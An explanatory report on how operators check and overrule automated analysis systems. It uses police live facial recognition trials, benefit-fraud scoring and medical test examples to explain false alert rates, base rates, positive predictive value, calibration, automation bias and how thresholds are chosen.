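# Operator skill and authority in work with automated analysis systems

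## What operators do when a system analyses cases for them

An automated analysis system is software that turns data into a score, alert, classification or recommendation for staff. Police forces use such systems to find wanted people in crowds, hospitals to mark suspicious areas on scans, benefit offices to pick out claims for investigation, employment services to rank job seekers, and software companies to review code changes. The operator is the staff member who receives the system's output and acts on it, checks it or passes it on.

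Anyone who runs or audits such a system has to know how often it is wrong and in which direction, whether operators have the skill to recognise its errors, and whether they can overrule it in practice. Researchers were writing about these problems in the early 1980s, when the operators worked in industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits.

### From a face to an arrest

Police in Western Australia trialled live facial recognition between 22 June and 31 October 2026. Officers parked a marked van in a public place, put up signs and set cameras on or near the van. According to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the software detected each face that came into view and computed a biometric template, a numerical description of the face's features. It then compared the template with those of people on an alert list, which covered people with outstanding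 warrants, suspects in serious offences, people under legal restrictions and missing persons.

Each comparison produced a similarity score, which was higher for faces that were more alike. The police had set a threshold beforehand, and the system raised an alert if a score reached or exceeded it. If no score reached the threshold, the system blurred the face on the operator's screen and immediately deleted the template.

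Under the Western Australia Police Force's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026), a trained operator and a second officer, the "engagement officer", must both confirm an alert before anyone acts on it. While the person keeps walking, they compare the two pictures and consider what might have misled the software. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), which sets the vocabulary for forces in England and Wales, lists the person's appearance and behaviour (a head covering, lowered eyes), the algorithm, and the surroundings (glare, rain, dim light). If the match still looks good, the engagement officer may speak to the person to establish who they are. An alert gives no power of arrest by itself, and the Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) classes it as a line of enquiry.

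Over 100 deployments the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and the system raised 292 alerts, of which the police counted nine as incorrect. They made 122 arrests. They also identified and spoke to 146 registered sex offenders, whom the police may want to check on without having any reason to arrest them. Even when the software identifies someone correctly, the operator and the officer still have to decide what to do. In London, too, some correct matches did not lead to an arrest. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records that in Ilford on 6 January the system used a list of 16,843 people and a threshold of 0.64, scanned roughly 18,285 faces in six hours and raised 12 alerts, all of them correct. Seven led to arrests, two to some other outcome and three to no action. In Harrow on the same day, officers took no action on six of 11 correct alerts.

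### Four outcomes and two rates

For every case that a system examines there are two possible truths and two possible outputs, which gives four outcomes.

| | System raises an alert | System raises no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Real case (the person is on the list) | Correct alert | Missed case |
| Not a real case (the person is not on the list) | False alert | Correct silence |

Two rates summarise the table, one for each row:

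- Detection rate = correct alerts ÷ (correct alerts + missed cases)
- False alert rate = false alerts ÷ (false alerts + correct silences)

If ten people on the list walk past the camera and the system raises an alert for nine of them, the detection rate is 90%. If it raises an alert for one of every 1,000 people who are not on the list, the false alert rate is 0.1%.

The College of Policing uses nearly the same definitions but divides false alerts by everyone who passes, including people on the list. The difference is negligible in a street crowd, where hardly anyone is on the list, but it grows where real cases are common. If a fraud team has 1,000 claims, 200 of them fraudulent, and its system wrongly flags 40 honest ones, the false alert rate is 5% of the 800 honest claims but 4% of all 1,000 claims. A buyer comparing two products needs to know which denominator each supplier used.

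The Western Australia trial produced nine false alerts among 1,380,882 faces, a rate of 0.00065%. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* gives 0.1% as the level forces should stay under in most scenarios, which would be about 1,380 false alerts for the same number of faces. A low false alert rate does not by itself mean that most alerts are correct, because the share of correct alerts (the positive predictive value) also depends on how rare real cases are.

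The detection rate is much harder to measure. A missed case leaves no record because the system raises no alert and deletes the template, so the Western Australian force's summary of results includes a count of false alerts but not of missed cases. According to the College of Policing, the only way to measure detection is to put known people, usually police staff, on a special list, send them through the crowd and count how many set off an alert. The College also warns against aiming for a high rate, since the changes that raise detection can also produce more false alerts than staff can handle.

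All four outcomes depend on agreement about what counts as a real case. In *Unblinking Eyes*, a paper on the ethics of automating camera surveillance, Macnish (2012) gives the example of an American airport programme in which officers watched passengers for signs of stress or deception. Between 2004 and 2008 they referred 14,104 people for interview, and 1,083 of those interviews ended in arrest, none for a terrorist offence. For the same work by the officers, all 14,104 referrals were false alerts if the programme was looking only for terrorists, but 13,021 were if it was also looking for ordinary criminals, as its documents allowed.

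Operators make errors of their own, and these combine with the system's. Suppose 100 people on a list pass a camera and the system raises alerts for 90. The operator compares the 90 pairs of pictures and wrongly dismisses nine. Officers then approach 81 people, so the software and operator together detect 81%, although the software alone detects 90%. In return, the operator should remove false alerts before they do harm. Macnish distinguishes false alerts that later checks remove from those that survive every check, because the harm differs so much. A passer-by whom the operator rules out at the screen never knows about the alert, but if the operator misses the error, an officer may stop and question that person.

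Figures from London give a rough idea of how many errors the operators' check removes. The Metropolitan Police reported that facial recognition falsely flagged ten people between September 2024 and September 2025, eight of them black. BBC News reported in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* that officers arrested none of the ten and never stopped four of them. The check therefore caught at most four of the ten errors before officers stopped anyone, and some of those four people may just have walked out of reach.

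### How much the operator gets to see

Macnish arranges surveillance on a scale by whether a person or a computer filters the information and decides what to do about it. The paper's remarks on what computers can recognise are long out of date, but the scale does not depend on them. In manual surveillance the operator does both. Glasgow in 2007 had eight operators for 420 monitors, so filtering mostly meant choosing which screens to ignore. In partial automation the computer filters and the operator decides. In full automation the computer does both, as when a speed camera records a speeding car, reads its plate and issues the fine. A system counts as partly automated only if the person intervenes while the case is still open, so auditing a sample of decisions a month later does not change the system's place on the scale.

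The Western Australian system is partly automated, like most of the systems in this report. Macnish makes a distinction among partly automated systems that matters a good deal for skill. A "blinkered" operator sees only the cases that the computer has selected, while an "unblinkered" operator still sees everything and also gets the computer's alerts.

A blinkered operator can reduce false alerts but cannot raise the detection rate, because cases the system misses do not appear on the screen. In the example above, ten of the 100 people set off no alert, so a blinkered operator cannot find them, however careful. An unblinkered operator who recognised four of the ten would bring the total from 81 to 85. The operator's screen in Western Australia, with its blurred faces, is close to the blinkered case, though officers on the street can still see who goes by. The blurring protects the privacy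 of people whom the police have no reason to look at, which Macnish counts as the main argument for the blinkered arrangement. It also gives the operator less scope to choose targets out of prejudice.

Both kinds of operator can become complacent. The unblinkered one may stop looking for anything the computer has not flagged, and so become blinkered in practice. The blinkered one may approve every alert without checking it. Macnish suggests deliberately leaving in some low-stakes false alerts, reasoning that an operator who knows that 60% of flagged cases are wrong will keep checking. This is a conjecture, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had earlier objected to a very similar idea on the grounds that operators who see a system fail artificially often will stop trusting it. Her short 1983 paper is still the usual starting point for the study of operators' skill.

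### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating most of a job can make the remaining work harder and leave the operator less prepared for it. The examples come from process plants and flight decks.

In this argument, the designer regards operators as unreliable and automates whatever can be specified. Operators keep the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. They monitor whether the automatic system is working properly and, when it is not, take over or call someone more experienced.

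Taking over from an automated system requires manual and mental skill, and both fade without use. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. People recall knowledge faster when they use it often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who must take over suddenly has no time to do this. Taking over also usually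 requires more skill than ordinary running, because something has gone wrong.

Monitoring the system is also hard. Vigilance experiments going back to the 1940s found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone must still notice when the alarms fail. A deeper problem is that the organisation installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since the operator cannot rework the computer's reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

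Early automated plants ran well partly because their operators had learned the job by hand, but the operators who replaced them would not have that background. The most reliable systems, in which people rarely need to step in, may need the most spending on training.

This argument applies only partly to staff who act on scores and alerts. Steering a process has no close counterpart in checking a face or a claim. Checking a system that judges better than the operator is more feasible when staff can test its output independently. A police operator can compare two photographs side by side, and an officer can ask for a name. A caseworker who sees a score for a job seeker's chance of still being out of work in a year has no comparable test, so checking the score is much closer to impossible. The point about lost practice seems to apply wherever the system now does the sorting that staff used to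 learn from.

Several papers from 2026 extend the argument to current uses of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research in which office workers who use generative AI move from producing material to evaluating it, which can go wrong in its own ways. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which covers software that carries out whole tasks by itself, adds newcomers who never acquire the basic skills, a group Bainbridge mentioned only as a worry for the future. It describes the evidence as "emerging", and this evidence is separate from studies that measure skill directly. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* is the closest fit to operators' work because it is about checking itself. If software also takes over the checking, people lose the practice that made them good at it.

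### What an operator needs in order to overrule

Operators in Western Australia have complete formal authority, meaning authority given by the rules, because nothing happens on an alert until two people have agreed to it. Effective authority is the actual ability to change the outcome, and it requires time, information and knowledge as well as permission. An operator who cannot see that two faces differ has the right to dismiss the alert but sees no reason to. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses part of this problem. It requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively and be aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's wrong output or to miss what it fails to flag. The Western Australian force also planned to check for over-reliance in its reviews.

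In the trial, 283 of the system's 292 alerts were correct, so an operator who confirmed every alert without looking would have been right 97% of the time. It would have been difficult to tell that operator from a careful colleague using the record of decisions. A good system also gives operators little practice at spotting false alerts. An operator who worked ten of the 100 deployments would have met, on average, about 28 correct alerts and one false one in the whole trial.

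Feedback also depends on whether anyone acts on the alert. Officers who approach someone find out whether the match was right, but when an operator dismisses an alert at the screen, the person walks on and nobody learns whether the dismissal was right. The College of Policing uses separate terms for the two situations, and calls a false alert "confirmed" only after an officer has spoken to the person. Operators who rarely overrule the system, and seldom hear the outcome when they do, have little chance to learn when to trust their own judgement over the score. This makes it easier to defer to the system on the next doubtful alert, which gives them no practice in judging one.

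## Working out how far to believe an alert

Before comparing the two pictures, an operator can know how often similar alerts turn out to be correct. This share is called the positive predictive value. It depends on the detection rate, the false alert rate and the base rate, which is the share of all examined cases that are real.

Positive predictive value = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false alert rate)]

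The formula divides correct alerts by all alerts, correct and false, with both expressed as shares of everyone examined.

Suppose 20,000 people walk past a camera, and five of them are on the list. If the system detects 80% of listed people, it raises four correct alerts. At a false alert rate of 1 in 1,000, the other 19,995 people set off about 20 false alerts, so four of the 24 alerts, or 17%, are correct. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, they set off an average of 0.2 false alerts, or one for every five crowds of this size, and about 95% of alerts are correct.

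It is easy to read the detection rate backwards. The 80% is the chance that a listed person sets off an alert. The chance that a person who sets off an alert is on the list may be 17% or 95% with the same detection rate, and it also shifts with the number of listed people in the crowd:

| Listed people among 20,000 | False alert rate 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% of alerts correct | 29% | 80% |
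| 5 | 17% | 67% | 95% |
| 25 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

As a rule of thumb, alerts are right more often than wrong when the base rate multiplied by the detection rate exceeds the false alert rate. If five people in 20,000 are listed and the system detects 80% of them, the false alert rate has to be below 1 in 5,000. A force could therefore meet the College of Policing's guide of 1 in 1,000 and still find that five out of six alerts are wrong.

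Base rates can differ widely even within one city. In the Metropolitan Police record for 2026, a deployment in Croydon on 16 April produced 18 correct alerts from about 12,510 faces, or one for every 700. A deployment near Leicester Square on 6 August, with the same threshold and a watchlist of almost the same length, produced one correct alert from about 28,189 faces. If the false alert rate were 1 in 100,000 in both places and these crowds were typical, about 99% of alerts in Croydon would be correct, but only 78% of those near Leicester Square. An operator who had learned in Croydon how far to trust the system would then trust it too much near Leicester Square.

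### Which total the false alerts are divided by

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives a false alert rate of 0.0003% for the year to September 2025, or ten false alerts among more than three million faces. That figure describes the risk to a passer-by, but an operator deciding whether to believe an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false. The force made 962 arrests in the same period, none of them after a false alert. If each arrest followed a separate alert, there were at least 972 alerts, of which at most about 1% were false. The share can be calculated directly from the force's record for 2026, up to 16 October, which shows about 2,880 alerts, of which officers confirmed 17 (0.6%) as false.

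So a wrong alert was extremely rare per face and fairly rare per alert, with the two percentages differing by a factor of more than a thousand. Either can appear in print as "the false alert rate". South East Londoner, a local news site, reported that the Met's rate fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Those figures can only be shares of alerts, since a system that wrongly flagged 87.5% of a crowd would be unusable. Comparing the 87.5% with the Met's per-face figure of 0.0003% would make the improvement look nearly two thousand times larger than it was.

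The wording can also hide the denominator. British Transport Police says in its public FAQ that, in the Metropolitan Police's experience, about 1 in 230,000 "recognitions" is incorrect. The 230,000 must be faces scanned, because the Met's system raises only a few thousand alerts a year, but most readers would take a recognition to be a match. The 2026 record shows one confirmed error per 170 or so alerts. It also misstates a rate. For Uxbridge on 1 October, the Met gave one false alert among 12,308 faces as 0.00008% instead of 0.008%, apparently because someone typed the fraction 0.00008 and added a percent sign. An auditor should recompute such rates from the counts.

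British Transport Police began a trial at London stations in February 2026. By June the force had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology and took the figures from the newspaper *Metro*. The false alert rate per face, 1 in 330,000, is slightly better than the Met's rate of roughly 1 in 300,000. Measured per alert, the result is as bad as possible, because the only alert was wrong. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that the total had passed 500,000 faces by late September, still with one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition.

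By comparison, more than 470,000 people walked past the Met's fixed cameras in Croydon between October 2025 and March 2026. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* reports one false alert and 173 arrests. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, at least 173 in 174 alerts were correct. The two forces scanned nearly the same number of faces and had the same number of false alerts, but their cameras picked out different numbers of people on a watchlist.

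There are two possible reasons, and the published counts don't show which is correct. The first is that few listed people passed through the stations. The British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) describes lists of several hundred to a few thousand entries, while the Met's run to about 18,000, and during the trial the British Transport Police listed only people they wanted themselves. The other is that listed people did pass through and the system missed them. The policy provides for tests with staff volunteers, which would show how likely such misses are.

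One alert is also very little evidence. Even if nine in ten alerts were correct in the long run, the first would still have a one in ten chance of being false. "Every alert was wrong" accurately describes the first months at the stations, but it is a poor guide to whether the next alert will be correct.

### Reading one row of a deployment record

The row for the Ilford deployment of 6 January lists 12 correct alerts from roughly 18,285 faces at a threshold of 0.64. All 12 are in the column for confirmed true alerts, so officers spoke to each person. The row is therefore good evidence that at least 12 people on the list walked through the area, or about one for every 1,500 faces.

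Twelve correct alerts with no false ones are weaker evidence about the system's errors. If a fifth of all alerts were false in the long run, a run of 12 correct ones would still happen about 7% of the time. If the system falsely flagged 1 in 10,000 people, a crowd of this size would still pass without a false alert about one time in six. The full record supports a much firmer conclusion because it has many more alerts. Around 50 of them are labelled "true" but "unconfirmed", and even if all of these were wrong, the false share would rise only from 0.6% to about 2.3%.

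The system doesn't record the cases it misses, so neither the row nor the full record has a column for them. The row would be the same whether the system detected 80% of the listed people who passed in Ilford, missing three of 15, or half of them, missing 12 of 24.

Testers can count the missed cases when they know who walked past the cameras. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of 401 volunteers, most of whom had walked past police cameras about ten times each in London and Cardiff. Staff scanned a badge at each pass, so the laboratory knew how many alerts there should have been. At the setting the laboratory used to summarise performance, the software detected 89% of passes, ranging from 84% to 93% by day and place. The Met uses another supplier's software, so the 89% cannot stand in for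 the figure missing from the Met's record. The volunteers had also been told not to look down at their phones as they approached, whereas people on a watchlist in a real crowd get no such instruction.

Three of the correct alerts in Ilford led to no action. The record does not include reasons, though officers may only have needed to check that someone was keeping to court conditions. Big Brother Watch objected, in comments to BBC News, that most of the people flagged in the Met's annual figures were not wanted for arrest. That objection uses a narrower definition of a real case. All 12 Ilford alerts were correct if a real case is anyone on the list, but only seven (58%) were if it is someone officers arrest. A force that publishes the first figure and defends the system by citing arrests should also publish the second.

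### Why a score of 0.64 does not mean 64%

British Transport Police's threshold of 0.64 is a similarity score, not the probability that an alert is correct, although the force calls it a "confidence threshold" in its public answers. The software calculates the score from two pictures alone, so it cannot take account of how many listed people are in the crowd, which affects that probability. At a threshold of 0.64, over 99% of the Met's confirmed alerts in 2026 were correct. British Transport Police's first alert at the same threshold was wrong, although the force uses an NEC algorithm that the Met had commissioned tests of. Scales also differ between suppliers. The National Physical Laboratory ran the Corsight software at thresholds from 35 to 70, and a 64 on that scale does not correspond to NEC's 0.64.

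Some systems report probabilities, such as a job seeker's chance of still being out of work in a year. Staff can take such a number literally only if it is calibrated, meaning that the predicted outcome happens as often as the score indicates. Of 200 job seekers with a score of 70%, about 140 should still be out of work a year later. If only 90 are, the score is too high in that range, and a caseworker should read 70% as 45%. To check calibration, someone has to group cases by score, wait for the outcomes, and compare the actual rate in each group with the scores.

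A calibrated score may still be useless. If 10% of job seekers are still out of work after a year, a system that gives everyone a score of 10% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show who is at higher risk. Scores also stop being calibrated when the base rate changes. Scores fitted in a year when jobs were plentiful will be too low in a recession, even if the system still ranks people in the right order.

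The same exercise would make similarity scores useful to operators. A force could count how many alerts proved correct at each kind of site, separating those that scored just above the threshold from those that scored well above it. The Met's published record cannot be used for this because it gives the threshold for each deployment but not the score of each alert.

The same score can also be less reliable for some groups than for others. With a threshold of 50 and a very long list, the National Physical Laboratory found false alerts on 2.7% of passes by Black women and on none by white volunteers. All 21 false alerts in that part of the test came from ten people, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though the laboratory judged the differences between groups statistically significant. An operator who saw a score of 50 from that software would have had more reason to doubt it if the person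 was a Black woman. At a threshold of 55 there were only seven false alerts, too few to show whether a difference remained.

### Why longer lists produce more false alerts

Each time the system compares a passing face with a picture on the list, it may find a chance resemblance. If the probability of a false match in one comparison is very small, the false alert rate is roughly that probability multiplied by the number of pictures, so a list ten times as long gives about ten times as many false alerts.

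The National Physical Laboratory used this rule to scale its results. It ran the test with about 180,000 pictures, far more than a police force would use, because false alerts would otherwise have been too rare to study. At a threshold of 55 it observed a false alert rate of 0.17%, from which it calculated rates of 1 in 5,700 for a list of 18,000 and 1 in 57,000 for a list of 1,800. That is about one false match in every 100 million comparisons. Checking 20,000 faces against 18,000 pictures takes 360 million comparisons, so it would be expected to produce three or four false matches. The detection rate barely changes with the size of the list, because a listed person has to match their own picture however many others there are.

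The effect of a longer list on the positive predictive value depends on who is added. With the laboratory's figures and a crowd of 20,000 that includes five people from the shorter list, the system raises about 4.5 correct alerts and 0.35 false ones, so 93% are correct. If the force lengthens the list to 18,000 by adding people who live elsewhere and never pass through, the system still raises about 4.5 correct alerts but 3.5 false ones, so only 56% are correct. If the longer list instead brought ten times as many listed people into the crowd, the share would stay at 93%. It therefore makes sense for the British Transport Police policy to restrict the list to people who may plausibly pass through the area.

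The policy also states that the number of people scanned affects the false alert rate more than the length of the list does. This is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's rule. Twice as many passers-by will set off about twice as many false alerts, but the rate is measured per passer-by, so it stays about the same. A dense crowd can still raise the rate if it slows the software or hides parts of faces.

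### False alerts that later checks remove

An alert usually goes through several checks, and the positive predictive value changes at each. In the first example above, 24 alerts reached the operator and four were correct. Suppose the operator accepts 90% of the correct alerts and dismisses 80% of the false ones. On average, 3.6 correct alerts and four false ones then go on to the officer, who can expect 47% to be correct instead of 17%. The proportion of correct alerts among those that pass one check is the base rate for the next.

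This calculation probably overestimates the operator's accuracy. False alerts involve the passers-by who most resemble someone on the list, rather than a random sample, and if the software confused two faces because they are alike, a person may well confuse them too. The British Transport Police policy calls for two false alert rates, one before the operator dismisses any alerts and one after. The difference between them measures how much the operator's check lowers the rate.

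*Unblinking Eyes* calls the errors that later checks remove "non-final" false positives and those that survive "final" ones. Macnish's example is the American airport programme, SPOT, whose officers observed an estimated two billion people between 2004 and 2008:

| Stage | People | Share whom officers arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | about 2 billion | 0.00005% |
| Second, closer screening | 151,943 | 0.7% |
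| Interview | 14,104 | 7.7% |

Officers made 1,083 arrests. Even if every arrest counts as a real case, which is the programme's broadest definition, 150,860 of the people who went through the closer screening were false alerts. Of these, 13,021 were also interviewed, and Macnish counts them as the final false positives. The first stage's errors were less than 0.01% of everyone observed, well within the police guide of 1 in 1,000. Yet more than 99% of the people selected at that stage, and 92% of those interviewed, were false alerts.

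Macnish argues that false alerts at an early stage may be acceptable, or even part of the design, if they have little effect on the person and a later stage removes them. An interview has a greater effect, as does a street stop like that of Shaun Thompson, whom the Met's cameras wrongly identified in February 2024. Early errors still take up the organisation's staff time and make the real cases harder to find.

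SPOT is also unusual because some of its missed cases came to light. Government auditors found that at least 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots had passed at least 23 times through airports that used the programme, and officers stopped none of them. Macnish thinks it unfair to call this a failure without knowing what the programme was for, since a person on the way to visit family may show no sign of stress. But even if officers had picked them out all 23 times, along with the same 150,000 or so other people, only about one selection in 6,500 would have been correct.

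### Whether staff can do this reasoning

Most of the evidence about professionals comes from medicine, where a positive test result is the equivalent of an alert. For *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results* (1978), Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and senior students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. If the test misses nobody, 1,000 people produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer, and the most common answer was 95%. *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (Manrai and colleagues, 2014) reports that 14 of 61 people at a Boston hospital answered the same question correctly.

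The format of the question greatly affects how often people answer it correctly. Natural frequencies are counts that keep the original group in view, such as "five of these 20,000 people are on the list, and four of the five set off an alert". The counts already include the base rate, so the reader only has to compare the number of correct alerts with the total number of alerts. In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences* (1998), Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors diagnostic problems, some with probabilities and others with natural frequencies. The doctors answered correctly 10% of the time with probabilities and 46% of the time with natural frequencies.

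Training can add to this. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) describes a session in which 160 gynaecologists were asked how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. Before the training, 21% chose the right answer from four options, slightly worse than guessing. After they learned to convert the percentages into natural frequencies, 87% did. The second test came at the end of the course, so it does not show whether the doctors still reasoned this way in their clinics a year later.

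Natural frequencies also help across the wider research, but by less. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined 35 studies and found that about 4% of people solved Bayesian problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. About three-quarters still failed with the better format, so an organisation that only rewrites its training slides should not assume that operators have understood them.

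The people in these studies also had every number they needed. A police operator rarely knows how many listed people are in the crowd, and may have only the supplier's detection rate. A tally from the same kind of site, such as "of the last 200 alerts here, 196 were correct", is more useful to the operator than the formula because it needs no calculation. The tally has to come from alerts that officers followed up, and someone has to restart it when the list, the threshold or the location changes.

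## Choosing the threshold and deciding who may change it

An organisation can change the share of correct alerts by moving the threshold, without changing the software. A higher threshold reduces false alerts but misses more real cases, and a lower one does the reverse. To choose well, someone has to estimate how clearly the system separates real cases from the rest and judge how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the early 1950s and psychologists soon applied to human perception, combines this estimate and judgement in a single rule for setting the threshold.

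### Two overlapping groups of scores

Suppose a benefit office scores 10,000 claims for signs of fraud, and 100 of them are fraudulent. On a chart of the scores, the honest claims would form a hump around their average, and the fraudulent claims would form a much smaller hump at higher scores. The two humps would overlap, because some honest claims look odd and some fraudulent ones look ordinary.

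In the simplest version of the theory, both humps are normal curves of equal width. The distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). If honest claims average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and d′ is 2, fraudulent claims average 2. With the threshold halfway between, at 1, the system flags 84% of the fraudulent claims and 16% of the honest ones. With the threshold at 2, it flags 50% of the fraudulent claims and 2.3% of the honest ones, and at 3 it flags 16% and 0.1%.

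Reducing both errors at once requires a larger d′, which takes better software or better data. With a d′ of 3, a threshold halfway between the averages catches 93% of the fraud and flags 7% of the honest claims.

### The threshold that costs least

The rule depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common a score is among real cases as among the others. For two normal curves of equal width, the ratio at a score x is e raised to the power (d′x − d′²/2). With a d′ of 2, the ratio is 1 at a score of 1, the halfway point between the curves, about 7 at a score of 2 and about 55 at a score of 3.

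The cheapest policy is to raise an alert when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate] × [cost of a false alert ÷ cost of a missed case]

Among claims with a particular score, the odds of fraud are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Flagging such a claim is worthwhile if the chance that it is fraudulent times the cost of missing fraud exceeds the chance that it is honest times the cost of a false alert. Rearranging that comparison gives the rule, which assumes that correctly flagging a claim, or correctly leaving it unflagged, costs nothing.

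With a base rate of 1%, the first bracket is 99. If a missed fraud costs 50 times as much as a false alert, the office should flag any claim with a likelihood ratio above 99 ÷ 50, or about 2. That puts the threshold at a score of 1.34, where the system detects about 75% of the fraud and flags 9% of honest claims. If a missed fraud costs ten times as much, the ratio must exceed 9.9, and the system detects about 44% of the fraud and flags 1.6% of honest claims.

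| Cost of a missed case, in false alerts | Best threshold | Detection rate | False alert rate | Correct alerts per 10,000 claims | False alerts per 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 44 | 158 |
| 50 | 1.34 | 75% | 9.0% | 75 | 890 |

More than nine in ten alerts are wrong at the 50-to-1 setting, but it is still the best setting available for those costs, so a low positive predictive value does not prove that a threshold is bad.

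Getting the cost ratio wrong can make the system worse than having none. Suppose the office picks the 50-to-1 threshold, but a missed fraud costs only as much as ten false alerts. The 890 false alerts and 25 or so missed frauds then cost the equivalent of about 1,145 false alerts, against 716 at the right threshold. With the system off, the office would miss all 100 frauds, which would cost the equivalent of 1,000 false alerts.

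The same rule is easier to apply to a calibrated probability. An alert is worthwhile when the probability that a case is real exceeds the cost of a false alert divided by the combined cost of a false alert and a missed case. If a missed case costs 50 times as much as a false alert, the threshold is 1 in 51, or about 2%. If it costs 10 times as much, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Managers can get the curves from software testing and the base rate from past cases, but they can't get the cost ratio from either. A manager who works from the office's budget alone will set the threshold too low, because the budget leaves out the harm to an honest claimant whose payments stop for six weeks.

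### When staff cannot check every alert

Suppose the fraud team can investigate only 200 of every 10,000 claims. At the 50-to-1 threshold, the system produces about 965 alerts. If staff investigate them in the order they arrive, the 200 they reach will include about 15 frauds. If they investigate the 200 with the highest scores instead, they will find about 44, the same as if the threshold were raised to 2.15.

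That is also the best threshold if missing a fraud is ten times as bad as raising a false alert. By giving the team time for 200 checks, the office has in effect chosen that ratio, regardless of the ratio in its policy document. If managers believe the ratio should be 50 to 1, they have an argument for more staff. Checking the other 760 or so alerts would find about 30 more frauds, which at that ratio would justify checking 1,500 false alerts, and the team would have to check only about 730.

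Spare capacity is no reason to lower the threshold. When investigators are idle, a false alert takes less time away from other work, but the investigation is just as unpleasant for an honest claimant.

### How the trade-off looks in a real system

British police use the Police National Database when they have a picture of an unknown suspect, typically a still from CCTV or a phone. Software from Cognitec compares the picture with about 19 million custody photographs and returns a list of possible matches that score above a threshold. Unlike live facial recognition in the street, these searches take place after the event.

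The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the software against a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. Testers made 3,513 searches for people who had a picture in the database and 3,914 for people who did not. The last column below is calculated for equal numbers of both kinds of search and shows the trade-off at each step down in threshold.

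| Threshold | Correct face returned when the person is in the database | False match when the person is not | Extra false matches per extra correct match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 21 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 65 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 adds almost no searches with a false match for each correct match gained. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 makes sense only for an organisation that would accept 65 searches with a false match to gain one correct match. These ratios are even higher if most searches concern people who have never been in custody.

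An organisation with a table like this does not need normal curves, because it can compare costs in the same way using the measured rates. Taken two columns at a time, these figures imply a d′ from 3.3 to 4.8 depending on the threshold, so the equal-width model is only a rough fit.

Error rates differed by race and sex. At 0.80 the software returned a false match in 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. At 0.70 the rates were 72% for Black women and 15% for white women. Lowering the threshold had reduced the ratio between the two groups of women from about 100 to about five but widened the gap from roughly ten percentage points to 57, so a headline writer could describe the same software's disparity as either "almost 100 times" or "about five times". The laboratory found no statistically significant difference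 in false matches at 0.85, and there were no false matches at 0.90. But at 0.90 the inequality appeared in missed matches instead, as the software found 99% of Asian men and only 83% of Black men.

False matches harm people in the database, since an officer may investigate the person whose custody photograph the software picked out. Most of those people look like the person in the search picture, so who is harmed depends heavily on whom the police search for. The laboratory calculated who would be wrongly matched if searches followed the pattern of arrests. Black women account for 1% of those arrests, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would make up 9% of the people the software wrongly put at the top of the list.

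### How police forces got the threshold lowered again

The Home Office commissioned the tests in winter 2023. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. Its documents record that the change greatly reduced the bias, but that the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14% and forces complained of losing investigative leads. The council reversed the decision the following month.

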